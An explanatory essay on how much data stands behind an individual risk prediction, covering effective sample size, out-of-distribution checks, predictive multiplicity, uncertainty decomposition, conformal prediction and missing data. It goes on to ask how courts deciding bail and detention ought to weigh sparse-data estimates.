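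Logistic regression assumes that every factor works in the same simple way, or nearly so, across the whole population, which lets it use thousands of dissimilar patients to estimate one person's risk. A random forest assumes much less, so it relies more on the few patients who resemble that person. The regression's median of 2,532 therefore does not mean that it has more information about each patient, and the figure is too optimistic if the assumption is wrong.

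Thomassen and colleagues also found that the ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong effective sample size. They tested it on simulated data, where they could calculate the true values. Its estimates were accurate for logistic regression and close for the elastic net, but much too high for the random forest and too low for the neural network. Bootstrapping can be applied to any kind of model, which Riley and colleagues present as an advantage in the article for doctors. But for many machine learning models, nobody has proved that the resulting spread is right.

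A variant called the parametric bootstrap did better for all five models, and the table above uses it. It keeps every patient instead of redrawing them, and gives each a new outcome simulated from the model's estimate, so a patient with an estimated 30% risk dies in about 30% of the simulated datasets. The test was favourable because the researchers used the same kind of model to generate the outcomes and to predict them, so they didn't test what happens when developers choose the wrong kind. They also fixed the models' settings in advance to save computing time.

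### Planning for rare profiles

The methods described so far measure precision after data collection. Developers can also work out beforehand how many people they need. Common rules for this aim for good performance across the population. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) shows how to plan for individual predictions as well.

Their method uses Fisher information, a measure of how much data reveal about the quantities a model has to estimate. In logistic regression, the total information is the number of people, N, multiplied by the average information per person, I. The standard error for someone with facts x is therefore

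$$s^2 = \frac{x\,I^{-1}x^{\mathsf T}}{N}$$

Developers can estimate every term on the right side of the equation except N before the study begins. They choose the most important predictors, including any that matter for fairness, such as sex or ethnicity. They then specify how common each combination of their values is and a provisional model, perhaps from an earlier study. From these they calculate I. They can enter a planned N to see how wide each person's interval would be, or choose the widest interval they will accept and solve for N.

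If the mix of people stays the same, everyone's effective sample size grows in proportion to N. In the invented rearrest data, the man gains about one effective case for every 40 people the developers add.

Riley and colleagues illustrate the planning method with a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes. It uses three warning signs: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The common rules require at least 453 people. With that many, the average interval would be 8 percentage points wide, but people with all three warning signs would have an estimated risk of 49% with an interval of 28–70%. The formula of Thomassen and colleagues gives that prediction an effective sample size of about 19. The study would need 9,126 people, about 20 times as many as the common rules require, to make every interval 10 points wide or narrower.

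They do not insist on the larger number. Doctors might give preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, and the whole interval of 28–70% is far above that. But if treatment began at 20%, they would want more precise estimates for people whose only warning sign is a previous ulcer or amputation, and whose risk is about 13%. They calculate that 1,224 people would be enough.

Their other example shows what happens when developers leave out a characteristic that defines a minority. They planned a model of kidney injury in intensive care, using records in which 72% of patients were White and 2% Asian. With 511 patients and ethnicity left out, the intervals averaged 17 points wide for both groups. With 795 patients and ethnicity included, they averaged 13 points for White patients and 35 for Asian patients. The first model looks fairer only because it assumes that ethnicity makes no difference once the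 other facts are known. If that is wrong, its narrower intervals for Asian patients are misleading. With all 20,413 patients in the records, there was much less reason for concern.

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) points out that the usual sample size calculations aim at average performance over many possible samples, so a single study of the recommended size can still fall well short of the target. Riley and colleagues also warn that their calculation depends on the provisional model. If developers try many more predictors than planned, the real intervals will be wider than calculated.

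### If the model has the wrong form

All these methods assume that the model has the right form, so they leave out model uncertainty. The formula for s uses one equation, and the bootstrap repeats one development procedure. When Thomassen and colleagues compared five models, the models gave the same patients substantially different risks. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* reports the same pattern for deep vein thrombosis, where models performed similarly overall but their predictions for individuals varied greatly.

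Developers could extend the bootstrap by choosing at random among several plausible methods each time they rebuild the model. Riley and colleagues mention this option in their 2023 article but think it is usually unnecessary or uninformative. The ovarian tumour study gives a reason to disagree, because the choice of methods, measurements and hospital mattered far more than the sample once the training set was large.

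In the invented data, one modelling choice can greatly change both the man's estimated risk and his effective sample size. Suppose the developers find ten people over 60 with many recent arrests, six of whom were rearrested. If they refit the same equation, his estimated risk rises only from 30% to about 32%, because the other 4,720 people outweigh these ten, and his effective sample size is still more than 120. If they instead add a term that lets recent arrests have a different effect on older people, the model estimates his risk from the ten alone, giving an estimate of 60% and an effective sample size of 10.

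## How can a system tell that a case is unlike its data?

The model in the last example gave the man over 60 a risk of 30% and an effective sample size of 119 before its data included anyone like him. An equation gives a figure for any combination of facts entered. To find out whether the data support that figure, developers need a separate check for out-of-distribution cases, meaning people whose recorded facts are unlike those in the training data. Several kinds of check exist, and each misses some of these people.

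### A curve extended beyond its data

A hypothetical instrument predicts rearrest from only the number of arrests in the past two years. Its training data contain 6,000 people, 1,000 for each number of arrests from zero to five. The rearrest rate rises from 20% among people with no arrests to 65% among people with five. A logistic regression fits these rates well, with each arrest multiplying the odds of rearrest by about 1.5. A defendant with 15 arrests then comes before the court.

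| Arrests | People in the data | Estimated risk | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 18–22% | 2,200 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 65% | 63–67% | 1,900 |
| 15 | 0 | 99% | 98.5–99.3% | 2,300 |

The interval is narrowest where there are no data. The standard error on the log-odds scale is more than four times as large at 15 arrests as at five, but the predicted probability at 15 is so close to 100% that the larger error makes little difference to it.

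Nothing in the records supports the 99% estimate. A curve that follows the same line up to five arrests and then stays flat at 65% fits the 6,000 records equally well. A decision tree would in effect use the flat curve, because it would put this man in the same branch as people with five arrests. If the flat curve is right, the estimate is 34 points too high, even though its interval is less than one point wide.

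### Distance from the training cases

One option is to set the prediction aside and measure how far the person's facts lie from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, d, does this with the formula

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

where x is the list of the person's facts, μ is the list of averages in the training data, and Σ is a table of how much the facts vary and how they vary together. With only one fact, d is the number of standard deviations between the person and the average.

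When a case is compared on several facts, an unusual combination increases the distance. Suppose the people in the data have an average age of 35, with a standard deviation of 10 years, and an average of three recent arrests, with a standard deviation of one. Older people tend to have fewer arrests (the correlation is −0.5). Two men of 61, one with one recent arrest and the other with five, are equally far from the average on each fact alone. But d is 2.7 for the man with one arrest and 4.6 for the man with five, because having many arrests at 61 goes against the general pattern. If the facts followed a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in 40 would have a distance of 2.7 or more, and about one in 40,000 would have 4.6 or more.

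The formula describes the data with a single centre and a single spread, which can be badly wrong. If the data consist of young people with many arrests and old people with few, a middle-aged person with a middling number of arrests may be right at the centre but unlike anyone in the data.

A nearest-neighbour check avoids this problem. The software puts the facts on a common scale, finds, say, the ten training cases closest to the person, and averages their distances. It then flags the person if 99% of the people in the training data have closer neighbours.

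The distance between two people depends on how the facts about them are scaled, because someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as one arrest. Distance also distinguishes people less well as the number of facts grows. If the facts are unrelated and their values follow a bell curve, the distance between two randomly chosen people typically varies by about half its average with two facts, but by only about a tenth with fifty, so a person's nearest neighbours are then hardly nearer than anyone else.

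Neither kind of distance accounts for outcomes. A person can be far from the data in ways unrelated to rearrest, and the estimate for someone close to the data can still be bad. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, accept that predictions tend to be less reliable far from the training data, but point out that distances do not account for systematic errors in the model.

### Disagreement between equally good models

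The rising curve and the flat curve fit the same records equally well but differ by 34 points for the man with 15 arrests. So another option is to build many models and see how much their predictions for one person differ. Bootstrapping the rising curve is not enough, because every refit would rise too.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that are about equally accurate give the same person different predictions. Their simplest example has 100 invented people, each described by two yes-or-no facts. Each of the four combinations of facts applies to 25 people, and the outcome occurs only when exactly one of the facts is true. No rule that adds up points can get all four combinations right, but four such rules each get three right and fail on a different one. Any two of these rules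 give different predictions for 50 people, yet all four are 75% accurate, so the data give no reason to prefer one to another.

They then looked at eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear. One covers 5,380 people assessed with COMPAS, a commercial instrument that American courts use. For each person, they searched for the most accurate points-based rule that would reverse that person's prediction. For 44% of people, that rule's error rate was within one percentage point of the best rule's 33%. A single rule within that margin reversed 17% of the predictions. Across the eight datasets, the share of people whose prediction could be reversed in this way ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, it was 73% for Black people and 37% for white people.

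Fitting 1,100 ordinary regressions with different settings to the main COMPAS data needs less computation, but it found conflicting predictions for only 10% of people, compared with 44% for the more demanding method. Agreement among a few refitted models is therefore weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

However, models can give conflicting yes-or-no predictions about a person even when the data include many similar cases. If the person's risk is just above the cut-off, a small change to the model can move it below. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 points-based models of similar accuracy using data from RisCanvi, an instrument used in Catalan prisons, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed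 about nearly 70% of the people. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off.

Multiplicity was milder here than in the COMPAS data, perhaps because Singh and Castillo accepted only models that met extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's risk because of an adverse fact. They suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with the models they started from, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as future reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

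Yes-or-no predictions can also agree when the risk estimates are far apart. Both curves put the man with 15 arrests above 50%, so both predict rearrest if the cut-off is 50%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) defines the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that competing models give one person. For this man, it would cover at least 65–99%.

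In the ovarian tumour study, Barreñada and colleagues measured similar ranges for real patients. With 10,000 training patients, drawing a new sample moved the least stable patient's estimate by only about 14 points. When they also varied the modelling and the data, the range was about 6 points for the most stable patient and 98 for the least stable. Most of the variations were choices that competent researchers might make, such as whether to use regression or decision trees, how to select variables, how to define the size of the tumour, and whether to take training patients from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. For some patients, about half the models put the risk above the 10% threshold and half below.

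A wide range shows that such choices matter for this patient, but a narrow range is less informative because it covers only the choices somebody tried.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Many machine learning systems use disagreement between models to report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Some use an ensemble, which is often the same neural network trained several times from different random starting values. Bayesian methods instead assign a probability to every possible version of the model, update these probabilities with the data, and draw versions at random from the result. Either way, each person gets a list of estimated risks, p, with an average of p̄. For a yes-or-no outcome, *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the split as

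$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose five models all give defendant A a risk of 30%, and give defendant B risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The total uncertainty, measured as variance, is 0.21 for each defendant. All of A's is aleatoric, while B's is 0.19 aleatoric and 0.02 epistemic.

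A more common version replaces variance with entropy, another measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. For B, that is 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07 bits.

In both versions, the total depends only on the average risk, so a judge shown only the total would learn nothing beyond the 30%. Even the epistemic part may largely depend on the predicted risk. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a Bayesian model to predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy. In both patient groups, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were highest for predictions near 50% and fell towards 0% and 100%. A patient unlike those in the training data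 could therefore get a low uncertainty score if their estimated risk was 2%.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that these methods are incomplete because models can agree and all be wrong. They trained ten neural networks on points from an invented curve, part of which wiggles sharply and has almost no noise. The networks all flattened the wiggles in much the same way. Nearly all the uncertainty in that part was epistemic, but the epistemic estimate was low because the networks agreed, and the aleatoric estimate was high because the points lay far from the flattened curve.

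Networks trained on one dataset also can't show how much their predictions would have changed with a different dataset. When the researchers drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, the predictions varied more than the original ensemble had suggested. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a more extreme example. In a court version of it, all the training records come from one county and the defendant comes from another, where the rearrest rate is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The records don't show which rate is right, so the best single estimate is 50%. As eight neural networks trained longer on this problem, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale, stayed at 0.3681. A few records from the defendant's county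 would reduce that uncertainty, but a million more from the original county would not.

This result applies to systems trained on many versions of a problem, which leads every network to the same answer. Instruments trained once on one dataset are closer to a situation that Young analyses with a simple linear model. There, the disagreement depends on a technical setting, the spread of the random starting values, so it can be far too high or far too low.

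Other critics question the division itself. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that disagreement among an ensemble's models can count as either kind of uncertainty. If a court will use one model from the ensemble, the disagreement reflects doubt about which one, and it is epistemic under the usual formulas. If the court will use the average of all the models, only one predictor remains, and all of its uncertainty is aleatoric under the same formulas. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two terms for too many different concepts, and proposes starting from the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong.

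*Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies to Jiménez and colleagues that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be trusted for individual cases if the estimate is calibrated. But the paper agrees with them that the spread of a calibrated model's estimates cannot reveal a systematic error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single figure, with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the true outcome. Developers set aside a group of people with known outcomes whose data weren't used in training. They score each person by how badly the outcome fits the model's prediction, for example as one minus the probability the model assigned to that outcome. Someone with a predicted 30% risk of rearrest scores 0.7 if rearrested and 0.3 if not.

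For a new defendant, the software works out the score that each possible outcome y would produce, and ranks it among the known scores:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of known scores at least as high as the score for } y}{n+1}$$

The prediction set contains every outcome whose p-value is above a chosen level. Suppose there are 999 known scores, of which 180 are at least 0.7 and 640 are at least 0.3. A defendant with a 30% risk then has a p-value of 18.1% for "rearrest" and 64.1% for "no rearrest", so the set contains both if the chosen level is 10%. If the level were 20%, the set would contain only "no rearrest".

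If the defendant comes from the same population as the 999 people, the score for the true outcome is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so the true outcome has a p-value of 10% or less at most one time in ten. In the long run, at least 90% of such sets therefore contain the true outcome, even if the model is poor.

But that 90% is an average over everyone. Suppose 2% of defendants are unusual and their sets contain the true outcome only 50% of the time. If everyone else's sets contain it 90.8% of the time, the overall rate is still about 90% (0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 90.8%). Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every possible combination of facts and still give useful sets.

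Developers can rank cases within each group separately, which gives a guarantee for that group. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), where n is the number of known outcomes in the group. If n is eight or fewer, this is too large to rule out either outcome at the 10% level, so the set always contains both. That is a sensible response to sparse data, but someone has to define the groups first.

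For a yes-or-no outcome, a set that contains both possibilities means the method cannot rule out either. Defendant A would get this set even if the court knew the rate for people like A was exactly 30%, because predicting "no rearrest" would be wrong 30% of the time. A and B can therefore get the same set even though one estimate rests on 1,000 cases and the other on 10.

A set with one outcome doesn't show that there are plenty of data either. The man with 15 arrests, whose estimated risk is 99%, would almost certainly get a set containing only "rearrest". With this kind of score, an empty set occurs when a model that is usually right gives someone a risk near 50%, so it doesn't show that the case is unusual. Jiménez and colleagues see conformal prediction as a useful addition to estimates of epistemic uncertainty, but not a replacement, because it does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

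The ranking is more useful here if the score is the distance to a person's nearest neighbours in the data. The p-value then measures how unusual the person's recorded facts are, and a cut-off of 1% wrongly flags at most about 1% of people who come from the same population as the data.

### The same score in different places

All these checks compare a defendant with one body of data. Even if he fits it perfectly, people with the same characteristics may reoffend at a different rate where he lives. These differences can be large, as they are for Static-99, an instrument for predicting sexual reoffending. In *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010) invented a 62-year-old man, Mr X, with a score of 7 and looked up his risk in the tables then available.

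| Source of the rate | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original Canadian and British samples | 39% | 45% |
| New combined samples, 2008 | 27% | 33.5% |
| Canadian treatment sample | 17.4% | 23% |
| Canadian high-risk, untreated sample | 32.7% | 42.8% |

A separate correction for age put the five-year risk for men over 60 at only 9.1%. The instrument's developers attributed the fall from the original rates to a general decline in sexual reoffending since the 1970s and 1980s. The studies also defined reoffending differently, with some counting new charges and others only convictions. The developers advised evaluators to use professional judgement to decide where a person belonged. A revised instrument, Static-99R, narrowed the gap, but its five-year rates for Mr X still ran from 8.7% in routine prison samples to 20.1% in high-risk ones.

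A clinician would also have to decide which rate applied, so Sreenivasan and colleagues' argument for more clinical judgement does not follow from these figures. Checking Mr X's ten answers cannot settle which sample he belongs to either, because each sample has its own rate for the same score. The rates date from 2010 or earlier, so they are not a guide to the instrument's current tables.

Developers have to compare places to detect this kind of uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues recommend collecting data at several centres, building the model without one of them, testing it on the centre left out, and repeating this for each centre. The variation in the results indicates how far off the model might be somewhere new. They also suggest that each place test the model locally and update it if necessary. A court system could do the same with its counties.

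### Facts that nobody recorded

A missing fact can make all these checks fail at once, because they use only the recorded facts. The man with three convictions abroad shows how large the error can be. Suppose the data include 10,000 people with the same clean record as his, and 15% of them were later rearrested (interval 14.3–15.7%). Of these people, 100 have foreign convictions that the database omits, and 60% of that group were rearrested. The rate for the other 9,900 is about 14.5%, so the hidden group hardly affects the average. The model's estimate of 15% is correct for the 10,000 as a whole but 45 points too low for this man. Neither more records of the same kind nor a calibration test would reveal the problem. Someone has to obtain the missing fact from another source, such as a foreign police force or the man himself.

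Static-99 has no items for several facts about Mr X, some of which suggest a higher risk and others a lower one. He has admitted to 20 victims, and a recent laboratory test measured arousal to recordings of rape. But he has also completed every stage of the hospital's treatment programme, and nerve damage from diabetes limits his mobility. An evaluator who reads his file can see that the score leaves these facts out, but cannot look up how much they should change it.

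### Blank fields

A blank field is easier to deal with because the software can detect it, and the developers decide how the software then handles it. Suppose an instrument uses earlier failures to appear in court, but a defendant's record has no entry for them. Based on the rest of his record, his risk would be 20% if he had always appeared and 45% if he had not. Among people with otherwise similar records, 60% had always appeared.

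| Treatment of the blank | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reject incomplete records | No estimate | People with patchy records get no help from the instrument |
| Count it as "none" | 20% | Missing information looks like good behaviour |
| Average over the likely values | 30% | The judge cannot see that part of the record is a guess |
| Treat "blank" as a category of its own | The rate among people with blanks, perhaps 35% | Clerks elsewhere may leave fields blank for other reasons |
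| Show the result for each possible value | 20% or 45% | There is no single figure |

Researchers often discard incomplete records before analysis. Marx and colleagues did so with all eight of their datasets, so their results do not cover people with gaps in their files. Barreñada and colleagues count unjustified discarding among the poor practices repeatedly found in reviews. In their own data, 31% of patients had no result for a blood test called CA125, and these gaps were related to how the tumour looked on the ultrasound scan. The team estimated the missing results from the other five predictors. This works if, among patients with the same five values, those without a test result are no different from those with one. Courts have less reason to assume that. A clerk may leave a field blank because the defendant has just arrived from another state, which could be related to his risk.

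Only the last row of the table shows the judge how much depends on the missing entry. If both values lead to the same decision, the court doesn't need to investigate further; if not, it knows which fact to find out.

Developers can also make some gaps in the data visible by adding a field for whether anyone searched foreign records. The file of the man with three convictions abroad would then show "not searched" instead of looking like a clean record. The instrument still couldn't estimate the effect of foreign convictions without outcome data for people whose foreign records were searched.

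## When should sparse data change the decision?

Two defendants, A and B, each have a predicted risk of 30%, but A's prediction comes from 1,000 similar cases and B's from ten. On the standard theory of decisions, a judge who knows this and has to choose now between detention and release should treat them the same, even though it seems natural to treat them differently.

### Only the average risk counts

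A judge can make the mistake of releasing someone who is then rearrested, or of detaining someone who would not have been. Suppose the first mistake does 3 units of harm and the second does 2. If the chance of rearrest is p, the expected harm is 3p from release and 2(1 − p) from detention. Detention does less expected harm when 3p exceeds 2(1 − p), which happens when p is above 40%.

At 30%, the expected loss is 0.9 points for release and 1.4 for detention, so the judge should release A. B's true rate is much less certain, but that doesn't change the expected loss. If the rate were equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the expected loss from release would be 0.3 or 1.5 points, which still averages 0.9. Expected loss changes in a straight line with the rate, so the possibilities above and below 30% cancel out.

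Mossman and Sellke apply this reasoning to confidence intervals. A's interval of 27–33% lies entirely below the 40% threshold, so the judge can be fairly sure of making the same decision as someone who knew the true rate. B's interval of 11–60% contains the threshold, so someone who knew the true rate might well decide against releasing her. They argue that it is still sensible to decide by which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

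The argument assumes that 30% is the best available estimate for both defendants, but the raw proportion from a few cases often isn't the best estimate. In Mossman's story of the penny jars, one sister sees nine Denver pennies in nine draws but prices the next ticket at 95 cents, not a dollar, because nine draws can't show that every penny in the jar is from Denver. The other sister has heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, so she uses the results from all the jars and sets different prices.

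The same adjustment can change a decision in court. Suppose five of the ten people most like a defendant were rearrested, but rates in comparable groups are mostly near 30%, and the developers give that background knowledge the weight of 20 cases. Their estimate is then (5 + 6)/(10 + 20), or 37%, and the judge should release the defendant. If 500 of 1,000 similar people were rearrested, the estimate would be 49.6% and the judge should detain the defendant. The amount of data matters here only because it changes the estimate. If the instrument has already made this adjustment, the judge shouldn't make it again.

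### When it pays to find out more

Judges can often postpone a decision and ask for more information. To tell whether that is worthwhile, we need to know how likely the true rate is to be on the other side of the threshold from the predicted rate.

Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a beta distribution. Beta(3,7) represents what someone would believe after seeing only three people who were rearrested and seven who weren't. Its average is 3/10, and it gives a 23% chance that B's true rate is above 40%. For A, the distribution is Beta(300,700), and that chance is less than one in a billion.

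If the judge knew B's true rate, the expected loss from the decision would fall from 0.90 points to 0.79. More information about B is therefore worth at most 0.11 points, about a twentieth of the loss from one needless detention. More information about A is worth almost nothing.

Real inquiries are worth less because they don't reveal the true rate. Suppose a clerk can find the records of five more people like B. The estimate for B will pass 40% only if at least four of them were rearrested, which has about a 6% chance of happening, so the search is worth about 0.02 points. The same search is pointless for A, because even if all five had been rearrested, the estimate would rise only to 30.3%. If B has to wait in jail during the search, she bears much of the burden, and the judge may do better to release her straight away.

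These figures include only sampling uncertainty. If A's 1,000 cases come from another state, it may still be worth checking how the instrument performs locally.

### Combining the score with other evidence

Sparse data also affect how much a judge should change an estimate after hearing new evidence, but the effect depends on what that evidence is about.

Suppose a probation officer has records of five more people like the defendant, none of whom was rearrested. B's estimate falls from 30% (3/10) to 20% (3/15). A's falls from 30% (300/1,000) to 29.9% (300/1,005).

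Now suppose the evidence is about the defendant personally, such as a job that the employer has confirmed. Among people with similar records, 20% of those who are later rearrested have such a job, compared with 40% of those who aren't. The likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 40%, or 0.5. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio, so both defendants start with odds of 3 to 7 and end with 3 to 14, which is a risk of 17.6%.

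The job moves both estimates equally because it helps predict whether this defendant will be among those rearrested, but doesn't help establish the rate in the defendant's group. Before hearing about the job, the judge expects 30 in 100 people like B to be rearrested, just as with A. Of those 30, six would have a job, as would 28 of the other 70. So six of the 34 people with jobs would be rearrested, or 17.6%, however many cases the 30% came from.

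So a judge should give other evidence about people like B more weight in her case than similar evidence in A's, because B's score has little data behind it. A letter from an employer should get the same weight in both cases.

But the likelihood ratio must be estimated too, and ten people like B are far too few for that. The figure of 0.5 must come from other defendants, and a confirmed job may mean something different for a woman of 58 with two recent burglaries.

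### Should an expert report one number?

Forensic scientists have long disputed a similar problem. When a DNA profile from a crime scene matches a suspect's, an expert may report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the suspect left the trace divided by its probability if someone else did. The second probability depends on how common the profile is, which the expert estimates from a database. Two experts can therefore report the same ratio from very different amounts of data.

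In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* (2016), Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue that the expert should report a single value. In their view, a probability already expresses someone's uncertainty, and putting a probability on it would start an endless regress. The expert should instead account for doubt about how common the profile is by averaging over its possible frequencies. They also point out that it is unclear how a court could multiply its odds by an interval.

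Averaging makes an expert with little data more cautious. *Response paper to "The likelihood of encapsulating all uncertainty"* (Slooten and Berger, 2017) gives the ratio as (m + n + 3)/(m + 2) if every frequency seemed equally plausible beforehand. Here m is the number of people in the database who have the characteristic, and n is the number who do not. The ratio is 6.5 with no matches among ten people and about 500 with none among 1,000.

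A court that hears only a low likelihood ratio can't tell why it is low. Sjerps (2016), in *Intervals for LRs panel*, points out that a value near one could mean that the evidence is weak or that the dataset is small. In *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), Sjerps and colleagues argue that a single number deprives courts of information they need to assess reliability. They imagine three experts who get the same ratio from different datasets, and think it would be misleading not to tell the court that the results differ in reliability. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues, in *Rejoinder*, question why the court needs to know this, since they consider each ratio to be the best assessment of the evidence already. They would leave differences between datasets to cross-examination.

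In an example from Slooten and Berger, an unknown criminal in an American city writes "colour", and so does the accused. One expert assumes that all British people, and nobody else, use this spelling, so he can use a database of 9,997 people, 98 of them British. Another expert does not assume this, so he uses only the 497 people whose spelling is on record, three of whom write "colour". Both get a likelihood ratio of 100. If they then saw 100 new records, up to four of which had the British spelling, the first expert's ratio would be between 97 and 101 and the second's between 67 and 120. Slooten and Berger conclude that the spread of possible ratios can help decide whether to collect more data, but should not change how anyone uses the ratio of 100 today. Also, the first expert's ratio is steadier only because he made an assumption that could be wrong.

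Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence*, raise the more basic objection that the decision theory behind the single number applies to people making their own decisions, not to an expert passing information to someone else. *Response to "Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Evidence"* (2018) says that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the approach, since everyone agrees that courts shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without further consideration, and courts often explore its basis. The wider argument about probability in court continues. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken), a reply to a 2026 article, argues that a lack of frequency data is not an insurmountable obstacle to assigning a probability.

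For risk scores, Lund and Iyer's objection seems right. A judge who is told only that B's risk is 30%, and then hears about the probation officer's five cases, can't revise the risk to 20% without also knowing the number ten. The developer could do the calculation but isn't in the courtroom. Even Taroni and colleagues don't object to intervals for a proportion in a population, and the rearrest rate among people like B is such a proportion.

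### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike acting on poorly known probabilities, even when they have no way to improve the estimates. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black. But if yellow also wins, they prefer black or yellow to red or yellow. The first choice makes sense only if black is less likely than red, and the second only if it is more likely. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

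In an influential 1989 theory by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, people judge each option by its worst expected result over a range of plausible probabilities. We can apply it to the two defendants by using their confidence intervals as the ranges. For A, the worst expected loss is about 1.0 points from release (at a rate of 33%) and about 1.5 from detention (at 27%), so the judge releases A. For B, it is 1.81 points from release (at 60%) and 1.78 from detention (at 11%), so the judge detains her. The estimated risk is the same, but B goes to jail because the court knows less about people like her. Ambiguity aversion therefore does not necessarily protect defendants, and it works against B here because the example counts a wrongful release as worse than a needless detention.

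Critics consider this kind of caution irrational. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that someone betting on a draw from an urn with an unknown mixture of two colours can toss a coin to choose a colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the mixture. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity-averse people may turn down free information or abandon their own plans. Defenders reply that when people know too little to settle on one probability, it isn't irrational to act without one. Even if the defenders are right, a judge's personal dislike of unknown odds is a poor reason to take away someone else's liberty.

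### Weight of evidence in legal proof

Legal scholars have asked whether a court needs enough evidence as well as a high enough probability. Their debate is about the "weight of evidence" in Keynes's sense, the amount of relevant evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) notes that the phrase has several conflicting meanings and often refers to the logarithm of an odds ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one side.

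L. Jonathan Cohen's best-known example, from 1977, is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. If the organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence, the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win.

In Cohen's case, the organisers know the proportion of gatecrashers exactly, so in that respect the spectator is more like A than B, although the case is often cited as a warning about thin evidence. The organisers have no evidence about him in particular. If that is a good objection, it applies to every risk score, including those based on a million cases.

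Dale Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) distinguishes more sharply between A and B. Nance separates how strongly the evidence favours one side from whether the court has enough of it to decide, and connects the second question to what further evidence the parties could reasonably supply. On this view, ten cases may be enough if no others can be found. If the prosecution could easily have obtained the records of 200 more people like B but didn't, the court has a reason to hold that against it. This is close to the argument about the value of information, but it also settles who has to gather the evidence.

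### Who should bear the doubt?

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence before a state could confine someone indefinitely in a mental hospital. The court reasoned that the person should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state, because he has much more to lose.

One way to follow this principle is to treat a needless detention as a worse error. If it counts for 7 points instead of 2, the threshold rises from 40% to 70%. This protects all defendants, but A and B still get the same treatment.

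To protect people whose risk is poorly known, a court would need a rule about the rate itself. For example, the state might have to show a 95% probability that the true rate is above 40%. Taroni and colleagues accept such a rule for drink-driving, where the law can require the lower end of a 95% range for blood alcohol to be above the legal limit.

Under such a rule, a defendant with an estimated risk of 60% would go to jail if the estimate came from 1,000 cases but go free if it came from ten, because with six rearrests among ten people, the chance that the true rate is above 40% is only about 90%. Yet releasing this defendant has an expected loss of 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 for detention. Sjerps therefore describes giving a suspect the benefit of the doubt as a decision "not to be logical and coherent".

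A court could still defend the rule as fair. The state is asking for detention and holds the records, so it is reasonable for the state to lose if it has too few. The rule would also give the state a reason to collect better data. Mossman defends the mathematics of acting on the best estimate, but agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting. He regards that objection as moral or legal, and it can't be answered by calculating how precise an estimate is.

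The effect of sparse data then depends on who has to prove what. At a bail hearing under the 95% rule, B goes free. Suppose she applies for parole years later, with the same estimate based on the same ten cases. The board requires her to show a 95% probability that the true rate is below 40%. She can show only 77%, so she stays in prison.

### Who loses when predictions are withheld?

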